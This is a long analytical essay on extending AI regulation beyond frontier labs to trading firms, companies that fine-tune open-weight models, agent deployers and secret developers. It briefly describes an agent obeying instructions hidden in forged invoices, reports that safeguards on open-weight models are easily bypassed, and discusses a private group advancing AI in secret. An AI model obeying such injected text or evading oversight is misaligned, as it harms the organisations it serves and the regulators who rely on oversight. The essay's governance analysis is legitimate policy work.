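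Designation would let a financial regulator deal with a frontier lab directly, and the lab could not simply end the arrangement as it could with a private evaluator. But the regulator would have narrower concerns than an evaluator, mainly whether the service keeps running, whether attackers could corrupt it and how banks would manage without it. If a model ran without interruption but gave every bank the same bad advice, the supplier might have no incident to report. Designation also works only where firms depend on a supplier. Jane Street does not buy its price models, and a fund that has downloaded an open-weight model no longer depends on the company that made it.

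### Examiners inside the largest trading firms

The most direct response to the objection would be to follow the banking precedent and place examiners in the few trading firms with the largest AI operations. No major regulator appears to have proposed this, but American law provides a route. Under a 2010 law, a council of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary can designate a nonbank financial company as a threat to financial stability, which puts it under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The council has designated four companies, three insurers and the lending arm of General Electric, and none still has that status.

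The main obstacle would be finding and keeping staff, rather than cost. Teams of six at the five largest firms would need 30 people, fewer than half the number the OCC had at JPMorgan in 2012. But Jane Street's reported trading revenue for 2025 comes to about $11 million per employee, so the firm could easily outbid the government for anybody who understood its systems.

A more principled objection is that close supervision suggests official protection. Banks might lend more freely to a trading firm if they thought the Federal Reserve was watching it and would rescue it. The firm's owners could then take bigger risks with other people's money, which would largely defeat the purpose of having examiners there.

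Trading firms would probably object most strongly to losing secrecy, and they have won that argument before. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed that automated traders keep their source code available for inspection without a subpoena. Firms replied that the code was their most valuable property and that a leak from the government could ruin them. The CFTC softened the proposal in 2016, then abandoned it in 2020 and adopted general principles for exchanges instead.

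Examiners could learn a lot without seeing how a firm's model predicts prices. They could ask whether the firm runs any agents that write and execute code, which accounts and passwords those agents can use, and who can stop them. They could also ask staff, without warning on an ordinary afternoon, to shut down an agent, and time how long it takes for all its processes to end and all its orders to leave the market.

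## Which other private users of AI do the proposals leave out?

Plans for embedded evaluators also leave out most companies outside finance. Many companies adapt open-weight models or run a lab's models as agents with wide permissions, and a few well-funded developers may train models they never release. The best-documented harm from AI outside the labs comes from criminals who use cheap open-weight models, and these criminals would not let an evaluator in.

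### Companies that adapt open-weight models

Companies are turning to open-weight models mainly to save money. In January 2026 the dating app Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI that year, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year and has begun sending some of its users' requests to open-weight models. The American telecoms company AT&T runs about 40% of its AI workload on them and wants to reach 70% within a year. Both examples are from 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Financial Times reporting. But Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found that open-weight models were still far from the norm in business, though more popular in highly regulated industries.

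Some companies also fine-tune the models they download. Harvey, a San Francisco company that sells AI to lawyers, built its first in-house model on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026) relays Harvey's claim of "state-of-the-art performance" on complex legal tasks. Harvey has a product to sell, and the article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, but the claim is consistent with Bridgewater's results in finance.

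Fine-tuning can improve a model's capabilities or weaken its safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), a GovAI paper, warns that either change can make rules on the original developer ineffective. A company that fine-tunes a model can easily weaken its safeguards by accident. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples severely damaged a model's safety training. Researchers have seen similar damage in models adapted to biomedicine, finance and law, according to *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026).

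One reason fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training is that new training can overwrite what the model learned earlier. Another is that safety training often affects only the first few tokens of an answer. A model that starts with "I'm sorry" will probably go on to refuse. If a law firm fine-tunes it on thousands of examples that start with a direct answer, the model becomes more likely to start every answer that way, even when it should refuse.

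Suppose the original model refused 99% of harmful requests and the fine-tuned one refuses 90%. The law firm's staff might never notice, because they don't make such requests. But the model now complies with ten times as many harmful requests, which would matter if the firm later let it act on emails from strangers.

A company that downloads a model somebody else has fine-tuned may not know how that person trained it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) measured the loss of safety in publicly shared versions of two small open-weight models. The sample deliberately included some versions that people had made unsafe on purpose, so it can't show how common accidental damage is.

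### How far open-weight models lag behind

The danger from an adapted model depends partly on how capable the original was. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score.

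| Model | Score on 3 December 2026 | First proprietary model to reach that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |

The best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. By this method the lag grows every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November.

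Other measures give different estimates of the lag. The research organisation Epoch AI put the average since January 2026 at four months. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on a different index at its launch, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work, because developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or not.

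Therefore, if evaluators find a dangerous ability in a lab's newly released model, other organisations could probably download a model of similar general ability within about two to ten months. The delay could be longer for a model the lab has not released. As Raschka points out, labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

Evaluators at the company that released an open-weight model could test how well its safeguards survive fine-tuning, but they could not see what Harvey or anyone else did with the weights after downloading them. The company may also have no evaluators. Neither Moonshot nor Amazon is among the six companies that signed the White House Accord, and Amodei's plan would affect a Chinese developer only through an agreement between governments.

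### Companies that run a lab's models as agents

A company that buys access to a lab's model doesn't change the weights, so what evaluators have learned about the model's tendencies still applies. But how much harm the model can do depends on the permissions and supervision the company gives it.

Kwon and Casper write that those permissions can be much wider for an internal system than for a public chatbot. An internal system might run code on the company's servers, change the software the company relies on and use other AI systems. Employees may also be able to rewrite the system's instructions, so a badly worded prompt could send it towards a harmful goal just as a malicious one could. Kwon and Casper are writing about companies that develop their own AI, but a bought model can do the same things if its owner connects it to the same tools.

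Suppose that evaluators at a lab find that a model obeys instructions hidden in a document 1% of the time. Two companies use the model to process invoices, and each receives 500 forged ones a year containing an instruction to pay a criminal. Each company's agent obeys about five, so the evaluators' figure is right for both. At one company, the agent can only draft payments, and a clerk who phones the supplier stops all five. At the other, the agent can pay up to $50,000 without approval, so the company could lose up to $250,000 a year.

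*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that when frontier labs' models reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. An ordinary company that leaves passwords where its AI agents can read them creates a similar opportunity, probably with fewer people watching. But these were hacking tests, so they don't show how often an agent would reuse exposed credentials during routine work such as processing invoices.

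Most mistakes by a company's agent would hurt the company, so it has a good reason to set sensible limits. It has less reason when other people are harmed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has issued guidance on frontier AI, and Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* lists software supply chains among the things a company's own use of AI can put at risk. If a software company's agent adds insecure code to a program, every customer who installs the program gets the flaw.

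Claim 1 of the objection does not cover these companies, because they neither train nor adapt a model. It still matters that the proposals leave them out, since far more companies can afford to run an agent than to train a frontier model.

### Developers that release nothing

Safe Superintelligence is the best-known company that planned to develop advanced AI without selling anything along the way. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 and announced that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 investors had reportedly valued it at about $32 billion, although it had no product. Sutskever later said the plan might change.

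Under the FRONTIER Act, a company like this would not have a large developer's duties while it had no revenue. Amodei's principles would cover it if it was at or near the frontier, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was, because they would have no model to test. A regulator would at least know that Safe Superintelligence exists and could ask it. A developer that had not announced itself would be harder to find, and there is no public evidence that any such developer has a frontier model.

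### Gaps in the rules for internal use

Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules treat AI that a company uses only internally: the EU AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps, each present in some form in all four.

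| Gap | EU AI Act and code | California and New York | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear scope | A company's own use probably counts, unless it built the system solely for scientific research | Developers must review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word | Developers must cooperate with officials, but the ban on non-compliant deployment covers only outside release |
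| Compliance at fixed points | The developer must reassess a high-risk general model after a material change, but largely judges what is material | Large developers report every quarter and decide for themselves which changes to disclose in between | The bill treats deployment as a single event |
| Regulators' lack of information | Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market | Officials receive summaries of risk assessments, without the underlying test data | Officials can demand code, data and weights, but must first know whom to ask |

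Unclear scope is a limited problem for a frontier lab, because selling models already makes it a covered developer. It matters much more for a developer that releases nothing, which could ignore its duty to cooperate under the federal bill and never be affected by the deployment ban. The American rules are fairly clear for companies that fine-tune or buy models, and usually impose no duties on them.

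*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) has a similar limit. It proposes that developers disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models, but it defines those models by the work they do inside AI labs, such as AI research and model evaluation. An agent that ran an insurer's claims department would not count, however capable it was.

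Compliance checks at fixed points suit products that come in numbered versions. Labs constantly change their internal systems, but they also release versions that outsiders can test. A private user doesn't need versions. Suppose a company improves its agent once a week with new data, another tool or a higher spending limit, and each change makes it 5% more capable on some scale. No single change seems material, but after a 13-week quarter the agent is about 89% more capable (1.05^13 ≈ 1.89). This gap in assessment matters only if some rule requires an assessment in the first place, and most private users of general AI face no such rule.

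Of these gaps, the lack of information applies most strongly outside the labs. When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. A model used only internally produces none of this evidence. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. To establish that a law applies, a regulator needs to know how much compute a developer used and for what, but it often can't demand that information until it has established that the law applies.

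New York's RAISE Act partly solves this by requiring large frontier developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. But the register doesn't list the systems each developer runs internally, and it depends on developers registering themselves. Kwon and Casper conclude that insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations. SB 53 protects some employees who report risks, but the RAISE Act has no such protection.

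Kwon and Casper analysed the text of the rules as of January 2026 and did not document any company using these gaps to escape oversight. The later FRONTIER Act would narrow some of the gaps for large developers through its public register and ongoing outside assessments.

### Harm from AI outside the labs

On 24 November 2026, three NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The effects ranged from outages to compromised systems, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The officials said attackers were combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models" or with access to proprietary models bought from illegal resellers.

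The attacks exploited known weaknesses, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Martin (2026) adds in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that they are easy to detect for now, though future tools may be stealthier. AI has mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

The evidence is recent and incomplete. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported that experts had yet to see attacks increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Investigators may have needed time to recognise what was happening in September and October. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) reports that by December some security companies were turning away clients they lacked the capacity to help. These companies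 blamed AI for the rise in attacks, but others disagreed that AI was the cause.

Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that even older open-weight models can be powerful hacking tools for skilled users, and that their safeguards are easy to overcome. If he is right, open-weight models' lag behind the frontier gives limited protection, because attackers don't need the latest model to break into a badly defended organisation.

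These attacks are good evidence for claim 2, that models used outside the labs can cause serious harm. They are weaker evidence for the whole objection, because hacking is already a crime that police and security agencies pursue. There appears to be no comparable public record of serious harm from a law-abiding company's own fine-tuned model. That is mildly reassuring, but a company would often have no duty to disclose such an accident.

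### Could a private group advance AI in secret?

A developer might keep an AI system private if the system could do most AI research itself. The developer might gain more by using it to build a better one than by selling it. Publicity would also encourage rivals to speed up, attract thieves and perhaps lead a government to intervene.

AI workers would make the secret easier to keep, because the developer could monitor everything they wrote, erase their memories and keep them off the internet. The developer would also need fewer human staff. If each person who knows about a project has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 95% with 300 people and about 18% with 20.

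Satellite images can show a large data centre and its power supply, but not what the chips are computing. A company that already runs a large data centre for other work could switch some of it to AI research without building anything.

Another objection is that investors rarely put billions of dollars into a project with no customers. Safe Superintelligence is a partial exception, but it raised its money by announcing its goal. A company with large profits from another business would not need outside investors.

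Employees might still warn outsiders, but their warnings could be hard to believe, since AI companies' staff often make dramatic claims and nobody outside could test the model. Internal documents or records of the model's work would be more convincing, but copying them would be riskier for the employee.

The most difficult problem for a group outside the labs is that it would start from behind. If it downloaded an open-weight model three months behind the frontier and then made progress r times as fast as the labs, it would catch up after 3/(r − 1) months. That would take six months at 1.5 times the labs' speed and 30 months at 1.1 times, and at the same speed it would never catch up. If the labs' unreleased models are a further three months ahead, these times double.

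The group would have to outpace companies with more chips, more researchers and better models to help them. It might do so by discovering a much more efficient method, but those advantages make a lab more likely to discover it first. The labs may also be speeding up, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests. A group could stay a few months behind the labs at little cost by downloading the best open-weight models, but that would not give it a secret lead.

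Outside the frontier labs, a large trading firm is probably the most plausible secret developer of AI, because it already has chips, profits and a habit of secrecy. High-Flyer had the same advantages on a smaller scale, but it backed a separate company that published its models. Secret development would be easier still inside a frontier lab, which would not have to catch up, but embedded evaluators would have a good chance of noticing it.

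## Are there good reasons to regulate only the frontier labs?

There are good reasons to start with the frontier labs. They build the most capable general models, evaluators are scarce, and a law covering a few companies is easier to administer than one covering thousands. Two of the arguments would also justify permanent exemptions, one for most price models and one for ordinary businesses whose use of AI is harmless. No argument justifies permanently exempting a trading firm that runs its own powerful general model.

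### Dangerous abilities appear first in a few labs

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. By December two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated network with no deliberately planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). With their cyber safeguards off, they succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

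An evaluator inside a lab can learn of such an ability before outsiders have it, which gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview at first, and trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Inspecting trading firms would not have given defenders that warning.

The evidence comes from models that labs announce or submit for testing, so a more capable private model could exist without appearing in it. But there is no public sign of one, and a private developer would find it very hard to overtake the labs.

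A more serious weakness is that the labs' lead is short. In September, Fasano and colleagues found strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but Barry also puts the model only about half a year behind in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

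Suppose evaluators notice a new ability two months before a lab releases it, and an open-weight model has it six months after the release. The government then has eight months' warning. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress waited for the warning before passing a similar law for other users, most of that law's measures would start at least ten months after the open-weight model had the ability. The labs' lead is a good reason to regulate them first, but only if lawmakers prepare wider rules in advance.

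### A price model cannot design a weapon

Tests for help with biological weapons do not apply to a model that only outputs a price. The main dangers of such a model are trading losses, market manipulation and crashes. Market regulators, unlike an AI safety institute, have the trading records and legal powers to deal with those.

Koonin, writing for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, makes a similar distinction between applications of AI within a country and the development of ever more capable systems, but considers rules on applications "already underway and broadly feasible" and rules on frontier development much harder to enforce. If that is right, trading is one of the easier uses of AI to regulate, so difficulty of enforcement is a poor reason to leave it out.

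The argument justifies keeping most price models out of frontier AI laws permanently. However, it exempts models by type, regardless of who owns them, so a price model inside OpenAI would be exempt, while a hedge fund's language-model agent would not.

Some narrow models may also be dangerous. A model trained only on DNA sequences, for example, might help somebody design a virus. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that audit thresholds might take account of "particularly dangerous narrow AI systems".

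Models can also be more dangerous together than separately. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with two models: a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. A trading firm could create a similar combination by connecting a price model to an agent that can write code and send messages. The price model would show which price moves would be profitable, and the agent might find improper ways to cause them. A market regulator might notice the resulting trades, but probably wouldn't test what else the agent could do.

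Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money in financial markets. They point out that the risk depends partly on the developer's staff, strategies and other systems. They accept that rules on the use of AI could address some of this risk and would also cover other companies using AI in the same way.

### Skilled evaluators are scarce

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulators' time and technical competence would be scarce even with unlimited money, so governments should use them where the risk is greatest. Bullock adds that governments can't build such expertise in days or even months, and should start before they urgently need it. The draft federal bill Bullock assessed would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, $100 million a year. CAISI's staff could learn the work at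 a few labs and later apply it elsewhere.

Scarcity is a reason to send evaluators to the labs first, but not to send all of them there. Suppose there are five labs, each with flaws that would cause 100 units of harm a year, and a trading firm whose flaws would cause 10. Each team of evaluators that joins a company removes half of the remaining harm there. The first four teams at a lab would prevent 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 units, and a fifth would prevent about 3. The first team at the trading firm would prevent 5, so the best plan is to send the first 20 teams to the labs and the next one to the trading firm. If each team had six people, like Apollo Research's team at OpenAI, 120 evaluators would go to the labs before the trading firm got any.

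These numbers are invented, but it is realistic to expect the first visit to a company to achieve the most. One person from METR found serious flaws in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. Inspecting labs and inspecting trading firms also require partly different people. Somebody who knows how trading systems fail may be of little use in studying whether a language model is deceptive, so sending that person to a trading firm would take little away from the inspection of labs.

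### Wide rules burden harmless firms

Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of an overly wide rule is House Bill 1709, which Texas considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to things like jobs, loans or insurance. The bill defined a decision so broadly that advertising a job on social media might have counted, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. (Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business placing it, although by their own account the bill exempted small businesses. The point applies equally to a large employer.)

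Such rules could discourage useful experiments. An employee who wanted to try AI on a routine task might first need an assessment from the legal department, and senior managers would make most decisions about AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that the economic benefits of a general technology come largely from many people finding uses for it.

This is a convincing case against giving every business that uses AI the duties of a frontier lab, and it will remain convincing when evaluators are plentiful. But lawmakers could regulate more than a handful of labs without regulating the whole economy. Only a small number of trading firms are known to have tens of thousands of AI chips, and they can easily afford the paperwork.

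A narrow bill can also fail. California's SB 1047 covered only very large models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold but imposes lighter duties. Reducing what a law requires may therefore do more to get it passed than covering fewer companies.

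### Training compute is becoming a worse guide

A law limited to frontier labs has to define them, and most current laws use training compute. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives the original reasons for this choice. Among models of the same type, those trained with more compute are generally more capable. Compute is also fairly easy to measure, and a high threshold exempts small developers.

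The method worked best when most progress came from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. A regulator could see which companies were gathering chips for a larger run and roughly predict how capable the resulting model would be. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw growing evidence that this period was ending. Developers were gaining more from post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, and from inference compute, the computing power used to run a finished model.

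OpenAI's o1, an early example, reasons before it answers and usually does better with more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

GLM-5.3 is a more worrying example. According to Zhipu AI's published description, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements come from post-training. Yet it more than doubled the earlier model's scores on tests of exploiting software flaws. A regulator who knew only the pretraining compute would have expected no change. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do add later training to the total, but a total can't show whether a developer used the extra operations to train the model in hacking or in something harmless.

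*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that no threshold in current law counts inference compute. This could matter a great deal for a trading firm with 25,000 chips. The firm could download an open-weight model and run hundreds of copies on one problem, or let each copy reason for much longer than usual. Either approach might achieve far more than the model normally does, without any additional training compute.

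Even the training total is open to dispute. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations. The run fails at 60% and the developer restarts it from a version saved at 40%, which repeats a fifth of the work. The chips perform 1.08 × 10^26 operations in total, so the model is over the 10^26 threshold only if the repeated work counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask similar questions about synthetic data, which one model generates to train another, and about models that continue to learn while in use.

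Regulators also have to trust the developer's compute figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical way to check it. It also reports that compute for frontier training runs has doubled about every six months. If that continued for four years, the largest new run would use 256 times as much compute as today's largest. A fixed threshold would then cover many ordinary models, perhaps including some trained by trading firms. It would still miss a small model made dangerous by clever post-training.

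*Beyond Training* concludes that compute thresholds are useful for initially screening models but can't govern what happens after training. That seems right, since a model above the threshold probably deserves a closer look, but one below it isn't necessarily safe.

*Frontier AI Auditing* instead defines the frontier by performance, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This extends the frontier well beyond the labs. The best open-weight model was about three months behind in December, so a hedge fund running it would be using a frontier model. A law based on this definition would still have to state whether the fund or the original developer was responsible. The law would also be hard to apply to a secret model.

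### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid many of these problems by regulating companies rather than models, which they call entity-based regulation. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must be aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with reasoning or adaptability comparable to a person's. The wording is only an illustration, and they accept that lawmakers might prefer another sum or a test based only on compute spending.

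Once a company is covered, the rules apply to its activities as a whole. This suits AI because some serious risks don't come from any particular model. A lab might fail to protect a secret training method, for instance, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. The rules could also require regular reports on any new dangerous abilities, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

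Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. Regulators can approve each drug because what a company does after shipping a batch of pills rarely makes the pills more dangerous. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. AI systems are more like financial products, because their developers constantly change and monitor them. Embedded evaluators are well suited to this kind of supervision, since they examine a lab's staff, procedures and internal tools as well as its models.

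A proposal in Lawfare would apply the approach through a self-regulatory organisation like those used in finance. Its rules would legally bind all frontier developers, who could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court.

The sample trigger would treat private developers differently from the FRONTIER Act, as four invented companies show:

| Company | Covered by the sample trigger? | A frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act? |
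|---|---|---|
| Trading firm spending $3 billion a year on price models | No, because the models aren't general | No |
| Trading firm spending $200 million on one private language model above 10^26 operations | No, because it spends too little | Yes |
| Trading firm spending $1.5 billion a year on many general models, each below 10^26 operations | Yes | No |
| Start-up with no revenue, planning to spend $2 billion this year on a general model above 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes, once training passes the threshold |

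A company can't escape the sample trigger by keeping each model small or by having no revenue, but the trigger creates a new gap by leaving out a firm that trains one powerful model cheaply. It also depends on what the models are for, since somebody has to decide which spending was on general AI. A trading firm, for example, might record most of the cost of a language model as market research.

A company might also divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways of treating companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. The first reply also works for trading firms. The second works less well for them, because financial groups often have many subsidiaries for ordinary reasons and another one would not look suspicious.

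The case for entity-based regulation supports permanent special rules for the largest AI developers, but it doesn't require exempting everyone else. Ball and Ramakrishnan set narrow models aside and say explicitly that their approach should not be the only one. Their financial precedent also supports wider coverage, because American financial regulators supervise institutions of many sizes and vary the requirements.

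They also concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread far behind the frontier. They suggest stronger defences for critical infrastructure, and perhaps separate rules if only a manageable number of other firms have the dangerous systems. Strict limits on who may own or use powerful models might threaten personal liberty and might not work. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate the remaining risks. The problem became real about 14 months after they published that, when GLM-5.3 appeared.

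### Would rules on the labs push work elsewhere?

If only frontier labs have to admit evaluators and wait before using new models, some researchers might move to companies without those rules. A lab might also leave risky experiments to a partner that the law doesn't cover. Neither Ball and Ramakrishnan nor Caputo offers evidence that regulation has had either effect. Caputo does suggest that researchers might leave large labs to found their own, but the reason given is that new methods could need less compute, not regulation.

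The state laws are new and impose fairly light duties, so it would be too early to see much effect from them. Trading firms already recruit people who know how to train language models, but they also offer very high pay, so regulation would not necessarily be the cause if more of these people moved there.

Whether the rules covered new companies would depend on how they were written. A law that listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by name would not cover a company that their former employees founded later. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover that company as soon as it planned to spend enough on general AI.

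How much the rules burden a lab probably matters more. Admitting six evaluators is a small burden, so it gives few people a reason to leave. Amodei's proposed speed limit, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for each significantly more capable model, would be a larger one. If each wait delayed the labs by its full length, a developer outside the rules that started three months behind and otherwise kept pace would catch up within about two generations of models. In practice, the labs could do other research while they waited. Amodei's principles would also apply to a developer that close to the frontier, if a regulator knew it existed.

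## What oversight would reach AI developers and users outside the frontier labs?

At least seven kinds of rules could apply to a trading firm or another private user of AI. Reports on training runs, cloud customers and chips would help a government identify who could train a powerful model. Duties on deployers, liability and incident reporting could also cover firms that only adapt or run one. Audits would test what a private model can do. In the United States, most existing or proposed versions of these rules cover only frontier developers, exports or decisions about consumers.

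### Reporting large training runs

A reporting rule would require anyone planning a training run above a set amount of compute to tell the government beforehand, whatever business they are in. The United States nearly adopted such a rule. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies developing powerful AI. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, that would have made these reports routine.

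Companies would have reported every quarter on any training run of more than 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months, and on any cluster of networked machines they owned that was capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. The government could then have asked how the company protected its model weights and what its safety tests had found.

At 10^15 operations a second per chip, the cluster test requires 100,000 chips in one network. Jane Street's Texas data centre, with 4,032 GPUs, would reach about 4% of that, and XTX's whole fleet would reach about a quarter. The training test is easier to meet, because 25,000 chips could pass 10^26 operations in about four months. The training test also referred to any AI model, so it might have covered a very large price-prediction model that the frontier AI laws leave out. A firm could have argued, however, that the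 order was about general models with dangerous uses.

Officials would learn from a report, before training finished, that a trading firm was training a very large model, but not how capable the model was. Reporting would not cover a firm that fine-tuned an open-weight model or trained a thousand small ones. A firm could also choose not to report, and officials would need other records to catch it.

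President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the Bureau had finalised its rule. CSIS describes the new administration's approach as a sharp departure, emphasising beating China more than managing risk. The idea remains in New York's registration requirement and the FRONTIER Act's proposed register, but both apply only to large frontier developers.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

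Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious payments. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies renting out AI chips could do something similar. A provider would confirm the identity of anyone renting a very large number of chips, keep records of the rental and report it to the government.

Suppose a trading firm rents 30,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. At full speed they would perform 2.3 × 10^26 operations, so the provider could report that the firm had enough computing power to train a frontier model. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the total would be 9.3 × 10^25, just under the usual threshold. The bill would look the same if the firm had run thousands of small experiments instead. The provider might be able to tell the difference by monitoring traffic between the chips, because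 a single large run makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly. A trading firm would probably object to that much monitoring.

The biggest gap is privately owned data centres, which no cloud provider could report on. XTX, for example, is building its own in Finland. Each provider would also see only part of the computing of a firm like Jane Street, which rents from CoreWeave and reportedly from Crusoe, and has its own machines. Burdensome checks might even encourage firms to buy chips instead of renting them.

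The US Commerce Department proposed a limited version of such oversight in January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. CoreWeave would not have had to report Jane Street, an American trading firm, but might have had to report a foreign hedge fund.

Identity checks have had support from both parties, since they go back to an order Trump signed at the end of his first term. But the reporting of AI training rested on Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked before the department finalised the proposal. No final rule appears to have followed.

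### Chip registration and location checks

A chip register would record who bought each high-end AI chip and who owned it after every resale, so it would cover data centres that cloud providers cannot monitor. A regulator who noticed that a trading firm had acquired another 50,000 chips could ask what they were for.

A location check would let the regulator test the register from a distance. Each chip would hold a secret key. A server in a known place would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign the number with its key and send it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Several servers would narrow down its position.

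Neither measure would show what the chips were computing, so a cluster training price models would look exactly like one training a secret language model. Even a chip's manufacturer may lose track of it. Hashim and colleagues report that members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in early December about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier claim to have counted every chip Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed.

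Smuggling is also the reason for most American interest in tracking chips, so the proposals mainly concern exports. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips sent abroad, so it might cover XTX's chips in Finland and Hudson River Trading's in Norway, but not Jane Street's in Texas.

Export rules have been unstable. A Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 limited how many chips most countries could buy. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that these limits could rise if providers met security standards and agreed to strict reporting. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that the administration withdrew a planned replacement in March 2026, and that a former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreements within the government.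 No American law appears to require firms to register the chips they use in the United States.

### Duties on deployers

A duty on deployers applies regardless of who trained the AI system or how much compute they used. The best-known American example is a law Colorado passed in May 2024. It would have required companies that built or used "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the systems' effects every year.

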